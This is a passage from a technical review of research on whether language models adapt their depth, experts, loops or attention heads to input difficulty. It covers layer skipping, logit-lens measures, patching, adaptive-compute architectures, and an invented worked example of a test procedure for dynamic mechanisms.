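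With these predictions, OPT-175B generated text more than twice as fast as a standard optimized implementation, with no reported loss of quality. The hardware skipped the units that the predictors did not select, so the executed compute also depended on the input.

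## Do transformers use more layers on harder inputs?

A dense transformer runs all its layers on every prompt, but its output could still depend on more of them when a problem takes more steps. In a single forward pass, a layer can only build on what earlier layers have computed. A model that works out the birthplace of Anna's mother's employer one step at a time has to identify the mother and then the employer. A longer chain of steps should therefore need more layers, and its later steps should happen in later layers. Researchers disagree about whether pretrained models work this way, partly because they measure depth differently.

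### From update size to the depth score

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied several measures to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The simplest compares the length of a layer's update with the length of the residual stream it joins:

$$\frac{\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

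In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. The updates also changed direction near the middle, from pointing against the residual stream in most of the earlier layers, which erases features, to pointing along it in later layers, which strengthens them.

A small ratio doesn't mean that a layer does little, because the ratio can fall simply as the stream grows. Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all earlier ones. Ignoring the embedding, the stream has length $\sqrt{\ell - 1}$ before layer $\ell$, so the ratio is 1/2 at layer 5 and 1/8 at layer 65. This decline is too gradual to explain a sudden drop, but only an intervention can show whether the output depends on the smaller updates.

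One intervention is to skip a layer, passing the residual stream around it unchanged, and measure how much the updates of later layers change. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on later layers, but affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. When they skipped layers only at earlier token positions and measured the effect at later ones, skipping layers in the second half had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They concluded that late layers mostly refine the current prediction and don't compute intermediate results for later use. However, the remaining layers may compensate for the skipped one, as can happen when a head is ablated.

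Residual erasure tests how long the model needs the information at a token by replacing the residual stream at that position, after one layer, with an average stream. If erasing the "7" in a sum after layer 10 changes the answer but erasing it after layer 20 doesn't, the model finished using the information at that position between those layers. When a calculation has several steps, we'd expect the numbers for the later steps to stay important for longer. However, in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem stayed important until about the middle of the network. The results for two-hop factual questions were less clear.

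Erasure shows when the model last reads a token, which may be well before it uses the information. A model could copy every number to the answer position by layer 15 and then combine them one at a time in later layers. The weak interactions between late layers make this less likely, but erasure alone can't rule it out.

To compare many problems, Csordás and colleagues reduced each set of layer effects to one number, the depth score:

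$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the importance of layer $\ell$, measured by skipping the layer at earlier positions and recording the effect at later positions. The experiment used 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or number of hops. Qwen models used more of their layers than Llama models, but the number of layers used didn't depend on the problem.

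The depth score is an average location, so it can miss a change in the number of layers used. If only layers 5 and 6 matter on an easy problem and only layers 3 to 8 matter on a hard one, with equal weight on each layer, the score is 5.5 for both, although the hard problem uses three times as many layers. The score also leaves out anything the model computes at the answer position, because the experiment skips layers only at earlier positions. *DepthBench* (2026) notes that the first few layers are important in almost every architecture and can dominate an average over the whole network, so it examines only the last three quarters of the layers.

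### Effective depth on three benchmarks

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extends this work to twelve models based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It compares HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, with GSM8K and with AIME24, a high-school maths contest. The paper defines "effective depth" as the layer at which a model seems to switch from computation to refinement, and locates that layer in three ways.

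One measure of effective depth is the layer at which updates stop opposing the residual stream and start to reinforce it. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer to get the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. One of these defines effective depth as the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other as the layer where the overlap between the two predictions' top five tokens first exceeds 0.3.

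These are the results for the larger base models and for versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer:

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Update direction | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| R1-distilled 14B | Update direction | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| | Top-five overlap | 44 | 44 | 44 |
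| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Update direction | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| R1-distilled 32B | Update direction | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 58 | 58 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that effective depth doesn't depend on difficulty or on training for long reasoning. Their conclusion about training fits the table well. Reasoning models can do more steps by writing more tokens, without using more layers for each token.

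The first conclusion is mostly right, but the update-direction measure puts the transition one to four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models, and earlier in none. Between GSM8K and AIME24, however, the transition moves later in three models and earlier in four, so the shift may be due to the change from everyday text to mathematics rather than to difficulty. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are also unstable. By the KL measure, one 1.5-billion-parameter model has an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24.

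Other papers use "effective depth" for different quantities. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate it from how similar the stream is at different layers. Because the stream is a running sum, a model with $L$ layers would score only $2L/(L+1)$ even if all its updates were unrelated. For 64 layers, that is 1.97. Their scores of 1.15 to 2.30 for models with at least 7 billion parameters are therefore not evidence that most layers go unused.

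### Family stories with one-word answers

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests pretrained models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on stories about family relationships, a task with countable steps and a single-token answer. For example, a two-hop story introduces Michael's son John and then John's sister Elizabeth. It ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should continue with "daughter". The paper uses 100 generated test stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops.

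In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the right answer starting to appear at the same layer regardless of chain length. These models also had poor accuracy. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answer started to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

Curth and colleagues also patched the stream by layer and position, using about 30 stories per setting. They changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer, and then restored the original stream at a single position and layer. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, the model has not yet moved the relevant information to later positions. If restoring it at the final position brings back the original answer, the information has reached that position. The model moves the information in the layers between these two stages.

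In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the final position earlier on average, but not in stories with a wider mix of relations. The model may therefore use more layers on longer chains by starting sooner, which wouldn't raise a depth score.

But these stories are a weak test of serial computation. The original versions had only brothers and sisters, so a chain of any length ended in a sibling. After the change, a model could get the answer by finding the one relation that isn't a sibling, without working through ten steps. Longer chains also make longer prompts, so the model might move information sooner because there are more sentences to combine.

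### When a readable answer is not the end

Other studies also find that predictions settle later on harder inputs. *HyperLens* (2026) reports lower confidence in the deeper layers on hard tasks than on easy ones in almost all comparisons across eight language models. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) finds that predictions also settle later on harder tasks in models that work with tabular data.

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it were cut off at a given layer. If the right answer to an easy input already ranks first at that layer, the remaining layers are unnecessary in the narrow sense that the shortened model would also give the right answer. Whether the two models count as equivalent depends on how much difference between their outputs we tolerate.

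Suppose each of ten layers adds 1 to the right answer's logit. A wrong answer starts 2.5 logits ahead on an easy prompt and 7.5 ahead on a hard one. The right answer takes the lead after layer 3 on the easy prompt and after layer 8 on the hard one, even though every layer does the same thing on both. The hard prompt therefore needs more layers if we only require the top token to be right, but both prompts need all ten if we require the logits to be within 0.5 of their final values.

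Later layers can also replace an answer that was readable at earlier ones. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that their prompts didn't match this model's prompt format.

The layer at which an answer becomes readable also depends on the tool used to read it. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B-it in which one lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, while the logit lens does so only from layer 27. The model may have represented the answer even earlier, in a form that neither lens can decode.

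A more direct test is to remove layers and check whether the model still gives the same answer. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searches for a sequence of layers that gives the right answer on each input, and finds that simple inputs often need only a short one. This is better evidence of which layers are needed than a lens provides, but trying many sequences on one question can also produce a right answer by luck.

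### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Curth and colleagues found clearer signs of adaptive depth after training GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, here only in the attention layers. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, but the effects on depth differed:

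| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable later on longer chains | Little sign | Yes, especially in larger models |
| More layers used to move information on longer chains | Yes | Yes, with more layers used overall |
| Accuracy on 11–15 hops, after training on up to 10 | Maintained | Reduced |
| GPT-2 large's perplexity on ordinary text (15.6 before) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

The models with the clearest adaptive depth could no longer model ordinary language, as shown by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general model needs its early layers for work such as combining word fragments, which leaves fewer layers for the chain. LoRA didn't always preserve language ability either. With it, Pythia 410M's perplexity rose from 14.6 to 137.3.

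In the patching results for both kinds of fine-tuned model, information started moving at an earlier layer and finished arriving at a later one on longer chains. This matches the depth-score example, where more layers take part but their average location stays the same.

Csordás and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, their layer-skipping measure suggested much deeper computation, but individual examples showed a change only in the last one or two tokens before the answer. Models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, including standard transformers, did use more depth for later steps. They based that result on inspecting four examples manually, but it suggests that the architecture alone doesn't explain the fixed depth of pretrained models.

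### Why the studies disagree

Hu and colleagues averaged their measures over all the tokens of an answer, most of which may be easy even when the problem is hard. If a solution has 200 tokens and ten of them settle ten layers later than on an easier problem, the average moves by only half a layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that function words such as "the" settle early, while content words and recalled facts take more layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) therefore measures the share of tokens that settle late instead of averaging their depth. That share varies between models. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), 33% of tokens settled in the top quarter of layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 85% in gpt-oss-20B.

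Curth and colleagues make the same criticism of the depth score, where it applies less well. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect at any later position, so a few hard tokens couldn't get lost among many easy ones. The largest effect could still come from a token unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

Difficulty labels are a bigger problem, because a problem can be hard without needing more sequential steps. A MATH problem, for example, can be hard because it needs an unusual theorem. When a model writes out its working, later tokens can also build on the results already in the text, so an AIME24 solution can take many more steps than a GSM8K solution without any single token needing more layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) classifies benchmarks by how many steps must happen in sequence instead of by difficulty.

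That paper bases its classes on a theorem about the limits of depth. A transformer with $L$ layers can't compose $L$ functions in sequence if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the numerical precision in bits and $n$ the prompt length. The bound gives no practical estimate of how many steps a real model can do. Even for one layer and a million tokens, the right side is only about 2.4, while 32 heads of 128 dimensions at 16 bits give 65,536 on the left.

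The comparisons also mix solved and failed problems. Csordás and colleagues drew their examples at random, and Curth and colleagues patched stories whether or not the model had answered correctly. We can learn little about how many layers a model would need to answer correctly from how many it uses when it answers incorrectly. If a model guesses on long chains, the number of layers it uses could stay constant even though solving the chains would take more.

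### Chains of references and hidden rules

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) shows that pretrained models fail on even short chains of assignments. The models were given programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B", with lines from other chains mixed in, and asked for the value of D. The thirteen models tested could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Qwen3-8B, choosing among three values, was right 83.5% of the time when the chain had three lines, but only 41.5% when it had five. Extra layers didn't necessarily help. OLMo-3-32B has 64 layers and OLMo-3-7B has 32, but both could reliably follow only about 2.6 lines.

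Patching supported fixed depth, at least for the final step. In Qwen3-8B, the value reached the last position near layer 32 of 36, and this layer was almost the same whether the chain had one line or four. The model followed the references in earlier layers, starting with the one nearest the question.

Jin and colleagues then trained a LoRA with 65,537 parameters at the input of layer 14 and kept the rest of Qwen3-8B frozen. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. The LoRA caused the frozen layers to pass information about which chain a line belonged to from line to line. In 16-line programs, a linear probe could follow the chain as far as line 5 after layer 16, line 8 after layer 19 and line 16 after layer 22.

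They confirmed that the model needed these steps by blocking attention from each line to the line it refers to. Blocking it in layers 14–22 reduced accuracy on 6-, 8- and 12-line chains to 48–55%, about the same as guessing between two chains. Blocking it in layers 23–29 left accuracy at 98–100%. The frozen layers can therefore carry out a long sequence of steps, but without the LoRA they soon stop. Since the relay takes more layers to get further along the chain, longer chains probably need more layers, up to the point where the relay ends.

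*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) found the ordering of steps that Csordás and colleagues had looked for with residual erasure. It studied models trained to apply a hidden five-step rule without writing the steps down. In one case, patching the line for step 1 stopped changing the answer after layer 19. This cutoff came later for each successive step, reaching layer 30 for step 5. This is good evidence that successive steps use successive layers, but the models were trained on this kind of task, and the study compares steps within one rule rather than short rules with long ones.

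There is some evidence of composition without such training. In a task about months, *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) removed an intermediate result at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The representation that combines this result with another input normally grows sharply around layer 18. After the removal, it didn't, and it recovered only partly in later layers. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) also finds that neighbouring layers learn to produce effects together that they don't produce separately, but it doesn't establish whether problems with more sequential steps cause this coordination.

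Average depth can also change with input properties other than difficulty. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied an eight-layer model that predicts human moves and takes a player's skill rating as input. He ablated each attention head in turn, measured the effect on a move's logit, and averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by that effect. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. Deeper heads became more important, while one shallow head contributed about the same as before.

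As the rating rose, the average shifted no more for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one. Litman takes this as evidence that puzzle difficulty doesn't determine how far the computation moves. But this comparison only measures change across ratings, so it doesn't show whether harder puzzles use deeper layers at a fixed rating.

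## What do models built to vary their computation show?

In a dense transformer, researchers have to infer from interventions which layers an input uses. Some other architectures skip parts of the network for some tokens, and a log of the run shows which parts. A block skipped for a token can't have changed that token's vector, so the log sets an upper limit on how much computation the token used. Some of the blocks that ran may still have been unnecessary.

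### Choosing which tokens a block processes

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, put a router in front of some transformer blocks, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP. The router gives token $i$ a weight $r_i$, calculated from its vector $x_i$, and the block processes only the $k$ tokens with the highest weights:

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\tilde X) & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the top } k,\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

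Here $\tilde X$ is the set of chosen tokens and $f_i$ is the block's update to token $i$. In the best version, every other block had a router, and $k$ was 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence, or 12.5%. If such a model had 24 blocks, each token would go through the 12 ordinary ones and, on average, 1.5 of the 12 with routers.

Since $k$ is fixed, a hard text gets no more computation than an easy one of the same length, and only the division among its tokens changes. When the model generates text, it can't compare a token's weight with those of tokens it hasn't written yet, so Raposo and colleagues trained a predictor of whether each token would be in the top $k$. It was right at least 97% of the time. But because it classifies each token separately, the share of tokens it selects can differ from 12.5%, which makes the cap looser during generation.

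Models with random routing did drastically worse, so it matters which tokens a block processes. This control doesn't show whether the router responds to context, since a router that always favoured the same words might also beat random routing. In a preliminary analysis, tokens that went through more blocks tended to have less certain predictions. But when a token skips a block, other tokens can't attend to it there. The router may therefore select a token because later tokens need information from it, even if its own prediction is easy.

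### A variable number of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer usually sends every token to the same number of MLPs, called experts, so the input selects the experts but doesn't change the amount of computation. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of experts vary by token. Each expert $i$ has a cutoff $c_i$, and token $t$ goes to that expert if its router score $r_{t,i}$ is above $c_i$.

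The cutoff is a running average, over training batches, of the score that would admit one token in 16. A token therefore uses one of the 16 experts on average, but it could use none or all of them. (Another expert processes every token.) This average holds only over the training data as a whole, so one text can take more computation than another of the same length.

Sun and colleagues compared the cutoffs with an older method, in which each expert picks its top-scoring tokens from a single sequence. In 12-layer models, both methods gave early tokens more experts. The first token got about ten with the older method and about two with the cutoffs. The methods differed more in how the number of experts varied with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token. Tokens with higher loss used more experts under the older method. With the cutoffs, the number of experts varied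 less with loss and fell at high loss, and individual layers followed different patterns.

The model whose computation followed loss more closely performed worse, with a validation loss of 2.910 compared with 2.844 for the other model. Sun and colleagues attribute this largely to a mismatch between how the model routed tokens in training and in use.

Loss is a poor measure of difficulty here, because extra experts can lower it. Suppose that with one expert, an easy token has a loss of 2 and a hard token has a loss of 4. If the router gives the hard token three experts and its loss falls to 2, the two tokens look equally difficult, and the number of experts seems unrelated to difficulty. Measuring every token's loss with the same number of experts would be fairer, though some tokens, such as the digits of an unfamiliar phone number, would still have a high loss that no amount of computation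 could reduce.

The paper's examples also leave it unclear which tokens get the most computation. On maths problems, the main text lists punctuation among the tokens that get more experts, but according to the appendix it gets very few.

### Loops with a learned stopping point

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, runs $N$ layers $T$ times, which gives a depth of $NT$ with the weights of only $N$ layers. Because $T$ is fixed, every token gets the same computation. If the model instead learns when to stop, the number of loops can change from token to token while the weights stay the same.

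*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) introduces ANIRA, a model built to test whether the number of loops a model learns to use follows difficulty. ANIRA applies one block up to $D$ times, with $D = 14$ for the arithmetic task below and $D = 6$ for the others. Once a token stops, its vector stops changing, but other tokens can still attend to it.

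One version, ANIRA-E, chooses the number of loops before the first loop. The other, ANIRA-O, calculates after each loop the probability of stopping there, given that it hasn't already stopped. It stops once the cumulative probability reaches 0.5. If the probabilities after the first three loops are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.44 and 0.664, so the token stops after the third loop.

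The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p), \qquad p(d) \propto b^{-d},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the prediction error on the answer, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $q_i$ is the model's probability distribution over the number of loops for token $i$. When $b$ is greater than 1, $p$ favours small numbers, so extra loops carry a cost. The model gets no labels for difficulty. During training, the hardware runs all $D$ loops for every token and discards the updates after the stopping point, so the executed compute varies only when the trained model is in use.

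Moosa and colleagues chose tasks whose difficulty they could control or measure:

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MANO | Evaluate an arithmetic expression modulo 23 | 3 to 16 operators |
| BREVO | List everything that a node in a graph depends on | 3 to 30 nodes |
| DEPO | Find the node $K$ steps along a cycle | $K$, up to 4 |
| CLRS-Text | Solve one of 23 algorithmic problems, such as sorting | Size of the input |
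| LANO | Generate strings from an artificial grammar | Ambiguity of the string so far, according to a parser |

### Do the loops follow difficulty?

On the first four tasks, both versions used more loops on the answers to harder problems. On LANO, the rank correlation between the number of loops and the parser's measure of ambiguity was 0.67 for ANIRA-E and 0.46 for ANIRA-O.

For most of these tasks, harder problems are also longer, so the models might only be responding to length. DEPO rules this out, because a single token in the prompt gives the value of $K$. But that token also gives the difficulty, so a model could learn to run more loops when the token is a 4 without using them to take the four steps.

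The two versions seem to respond to different features of the problem. On BREVO, graph size accounted for 28% of the variation in ANIRA-E's loops that no other feature explained, and no other feature accounted for more than 4.4%. In ANIRA-O, graph size accounted for only 4.8%, about as much as the current depth of the search (5.2%). ANIRA-O therefore seems to follow the algorithm's progress more closely, although the evidence is correlational and covers only problems the models solved.

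Counting only the loops run on the answer can also miss part of the computation. On MANO, ANIRA-E ran the most loops on operators that begin the second half of a larger expression, and even more when the first half was long. It apparently began the calculation while processing the question.

The extra loops didn't help the models solve problems of unfamiliar sizes. On CLRS-Text, accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between those the models had trained on, though the number of loops continued to follow problem size. The limit of six loops can't explain the failures at in-between sizes, because the models solved larger problems within the same limit. On MANO expressions with more than 16 operators, accuracy also fell sharply for both versions, as well as for a looped model with a fixed number of loops and a standard transformer. ANIRA-O declined more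 slowly than the other looped models but still did badly.

Training on MANO and BREVO had two phases. The number of loops first rose quickly, often almost to the maximum, as the models learned easy problems and then harder ones. Then it fell without any loss of accuracy. A researcher who examined a model at the end of the first phase might conclude that the task needs nearly every loop, although the same model later learns to solve it with fewer.

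The link with difficulty disappeared on ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added both stopping rules to a looped Llama model with up to eight loops and tested it on grade-school maths questions. Adding one clause to the questions reduced ANIRA-E's accuracy from 45.7% to 24.1%, and adding two reduced it to 5.8%. The average number of loops stayed almost the same, at 6.06, 6.00 and 5.98. ANIRA-O used about four loops at every level. These averages include both solved and failed problems, as in the studies of depth in ordinary transformers, and nearly all the hardest problems were failures.

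### Are the extra loops necessary?

Even a perfect match between loops and difficulty wouldn't show that the answers depend on the extra loops. Here are two imaginary models with identical logs:

| Problem size | Loops run by both models | Loops needed in model A | Loops needed in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Large | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Both models vary how much computation they execute, but only A shows input-dependent resource use. To tell them apart, a researcher can stop each model after one loop, two loops, and so on, and find the smallest number of loops that preserves its answer at each problem size.

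Moosa and colleagues did part of this on BREVO. They could trade accuracy against computation by changing the total probability at which ANIRA-O stops, which suggests that some of the loops matter. They would have to break that result down by graph size to show that larger graphs need more loops.

### Wiring that changes at every token

Xiao and colleagues' LoomFormer architecture varies its connections rather than its amount of computation. An ordinary transformer can turn off whole heads but can't change the connections between them. LoomFormer adds a memory at each token, with 64 slots in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At every token, a head generates a key $k_i$ that determines which slots store its output, and a query $q_j$ for each of its inputs. The strength of the connection from output $i$ to input $j$ is $c_{ij} = \langle q_j, k_i\rangle$. The memory adds about 2% to the model's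 operations, regardless of the text.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much the wiring changes by subtracting each connection's average over all tokens and calculating the effective rank of the remainder. The effective rank is 1 if a token's wiring differs from the average by a single row-by-column pattern, the kind produced by switching whole heads on and off. It is 10 if the difference is a sum of ten equally strong patterns. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 26.4 out of a possible 64 and reached 41.0 in the deepest layers. About 71% of the variation around the average lay outside the strongest pattern.

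LoomFormer also had fewer heads that attended most to attention sinks. Xiao and colleagues count a head as "on" if the token it attends to most isn't one of the first two tokens or a common sink, such as a full stop. In layers 17–32, 74.4% of LoomFormer's heads were on, compared with 22.9% in Pythia-2.8B, a standard transformer trained on the same amount of text. LoomFormer's heads can't attend to the current token, but Pythia's figure was still only 21.2% under the same restriction.

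These percentages may exaggerate the difference in how many heads matter, because LoomFormer has gates that can shut a head off without a sink. Ablating the heads counted as on would show how many affect the output.

Xiao and colleagues tested the wiring causally on one prompt, a list of countries and capitals ending in "Germany:". The model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.65. When they made layer 19 read from the memory at the colon as it had at "Germany", the probability fell to 0.54. Doing this in every layer lowered it to 0.41. The prediction therefore depended on the wiring changing between the two tokens. The model might still use the same wiring at every colon. Substituting the wiring from a colon in an unrelated list would test this.

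At 432 million parameters, versions trained with fixed wiring kept 56% of LoomFormer's improvement over a standard transformer. The shortfall shows that training with rewiring helps, but it doesn't measure how much any particular input depends on rewiring.

### Checking methods against a known answer

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their tests on small transformers that they had trained to follow two rules. Models with routers or learned stopping points could also serve as controls, because researchers can log which blocks run for each token. They would run a circuit search without using the log, then compare its results with the log. If the search finds that a block's update matters for a token that skipped the block, that result is wrong. The log doesn't show whether the blocks that ran mattered, so researchers would also need ablations.

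Different methods need different controls. The depth score, for example, is the average layer number weighted by importance, and it can be computed over loops instead of layers. If every loop that runs is equally important, the score is 1.5 for a token that stops after two loops and 3.5 for one that stops after six, so it detects the change. But the score can miss a spread to both earlier and later layers, and a looped model can't be used to test for this because it can only add loops at the end. Mixture-of-Depths is a better control for this problem, since a token can skip an early or middle block and still go through a later one.

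Interventions in these models can also change the routing. Suppose a Mixture-of-Depths block processes only the two tokens with the highest router weights, and three tokens have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If patching raises the third token's weight to 0.85, the block no longer processes the second token, even though nobody patched it. Researchers can run each patch twice, once with the original routing fixed and once with the routing free to change. The difference between the results is the part of the effect due to the change in routing.

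## What evidence is enough to call a mechanism dynamic?

Two circuits can differ because of the search, the choice of prompts or the way other heads respond to an ablation, so it takes several tests to show that a mechanism is dynamic. The field has no standard procedure. The eight steps below combine tests from different studies, most of which used one or two of them.

All eight use the same example, which is invented, as are its numbers. A language model with 384 attention heads completes prompts such as "The coin is in box F and the map is in box B. Box F contains the". Each prompt lists 2, 4 or 8 entities (the objects in the boxes), and the claim is that the model uses more heads when it has more objects to track.

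### Steps 1 and 2: state the claim and match the prompts

Step 1 is to name the resource, the input property and the range of inputs before measuring anything. Otherwise, a researcher who finds no change in the number of heads can try layers, neurons and token positions until something changes. Curth and colleagues define adaptive depth use as effective depth increasing with task difficulty, which they measure by the number of family relations in a story. Moosa and colleagues argue that without an explicit measure of difficulty, nobody can interpret or refute a claim about how a model allocates computation.

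In the example, the resource is the number of whole heads the answer depends on, and the property is the number of objects. The range is the set of prompts the model answers correctly that have this wording and 2, 4 or 8 objects.

Step 2 is to vary the number of objects while holding everything else constant. Longer lists normally make longer prompts, so the researcher gives every prompt eight clauses and fills the spare ones with irrelevant statements such as "the window is open". The position of the answer can also change the circuit. Rai and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the first and eighth objects in a list had a Jaccard index of only 0.41, compared with 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions. The clause with the answer should therefore appear equally often in each of the eight slots, however many objects there are.

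Comparisons across word frequencies need similar care. For their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues used 703 lower-case words from each frequency band, with the same mix of word lengths. Their four larger models were also at least 92.9% accurate in every band, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain differences between the circuits.

If accuracy falls with the number of objects, the researcher can keep only the prompts the model gets right. This probably leaves the easier eight-object prompts, which should bias the test against the claim. Correct answers can still differ in confidence, so the example uses only prompts where the right object's logit is about 4 higher than its closest competitor's.

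### Steps 3 and 4: measure use and repeat the search

Step 3 is to intervene on the model to find which heads the answer depends on, because attention weights and output sizes don't show this. For each prompt, the researcher looks for the smallest set of heads that preserves the answer when resample ablation disables all the others. A set preserves the answer if the probability of the right object, counting only that object and its closest competitor, stays within 0.05 of its value in the full model.

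Choosing heads by their effect on a prompt and then testing them on the same prompt would bias the result, as it probably did in the study of retrieval heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which patches attention heads between pairs of inputs, avoids this by splitting the data. It tests all 1,152 heads one at a time on discovery pairs, patches the top 1, 2, 4 and so on together on validation pairs, and tests the chosen heads once on held-out pairs.

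To count the heads each prompt needs, the researcher writes 20 "siblings" of every test prompt, with the same layout but different objects, and uses them to rank the heads. The researcher then restores heads in that order on the test prompt until the answer is within the tolerance. If questions about different positions used different heads, ranking heads on all the eight-object prompts together would mix them, and each prompt would seem to need more heads than it does.

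Prompts with two objects need 10 heads on average, those with four need 14, and those with eight need 22. These are upper limits, since a different order might have given smaller sets.

Measuring use prompt by prompt takes a lot of compute. Curth and colleagues' patching needs a forward pass for every combination of relation, token and layer, so a story with 10 relations and 100 tokens would take 32,000 passes in a 32-layer model.

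Step 4 is to repeat the whole search with new prompts, because two searches on the same kind of prompt will also give different results. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiment, the gap between same-band and different-band overlap was only 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation across repeated runs. They recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.

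In the example, five runs give averages of 9–11, 13–15 and 21–23 heads. The researcher can test the difference by shuffling the three labels within each run, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement. If the number of objects made no difference, the averages would rise in the claimed order in all five runs with probability $1/6^5 = 1/7{,}776$.

### Step 5: test transfer in both directions

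A reliable difference in the number of heads doesn't show that eight-object prompts need different heads. Step 5 is to run each circuit on the other circuit's prompts, keeping only the connections the search selected. If the model uses extra heads for extra objects, the eight-object circuit should work on two-object prompts, but the two-object circuit should fail on eight-object ones.

A larger circuit may also transfer better simply because it is larger. The researcher therefore pads the two-object circuit with the 12 heads that rank next on two-object prompts, along with their connections, and tests it again. The table gives the share of prompts on which each circuit preserves the answer:

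| Circuit | Two-object prompts | Eight-object prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-object, 10 heads | 95% | 31% |
| Two-object, padded to 22 heads | 96% | 36% |
| Eight-object, 22 heads | 94% | 93% |

Padding hardly helps, so the eight-object prompts need particular heads that the two-object circuit lacks. This is evidence of selection.

Transfer also depends less on the search threshold than circuit size does. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved to the next threshold up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two to three, but the share of the benefit that transferred between bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

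### Step 6: cap the resource

If eight-object prompts need 22 heads, they should start to fail as soon as fewer are available, while two-object prompts should still work. To test this, the researcher takes the 22 heads of the eight-object circuit, leaves each prompt only the few that rank highest on its siblings, and ablates the rest. All heads outside the circuit keep running, so backup heads can compensate if the model has any. These are the shares of correct answers:

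| Heads available | 2 objects | 4 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 100% | 99% | 71% |
| 14 | 99% | 97% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% | 27% |
| 6 | 58% | 34% | 16% |

Guessing among the listed objects would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The order in which the groups fail is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to a model may affect harder problems first. Better evidence for resource use is that each group begins to fail when the number of available heads drops below its count from step 3.

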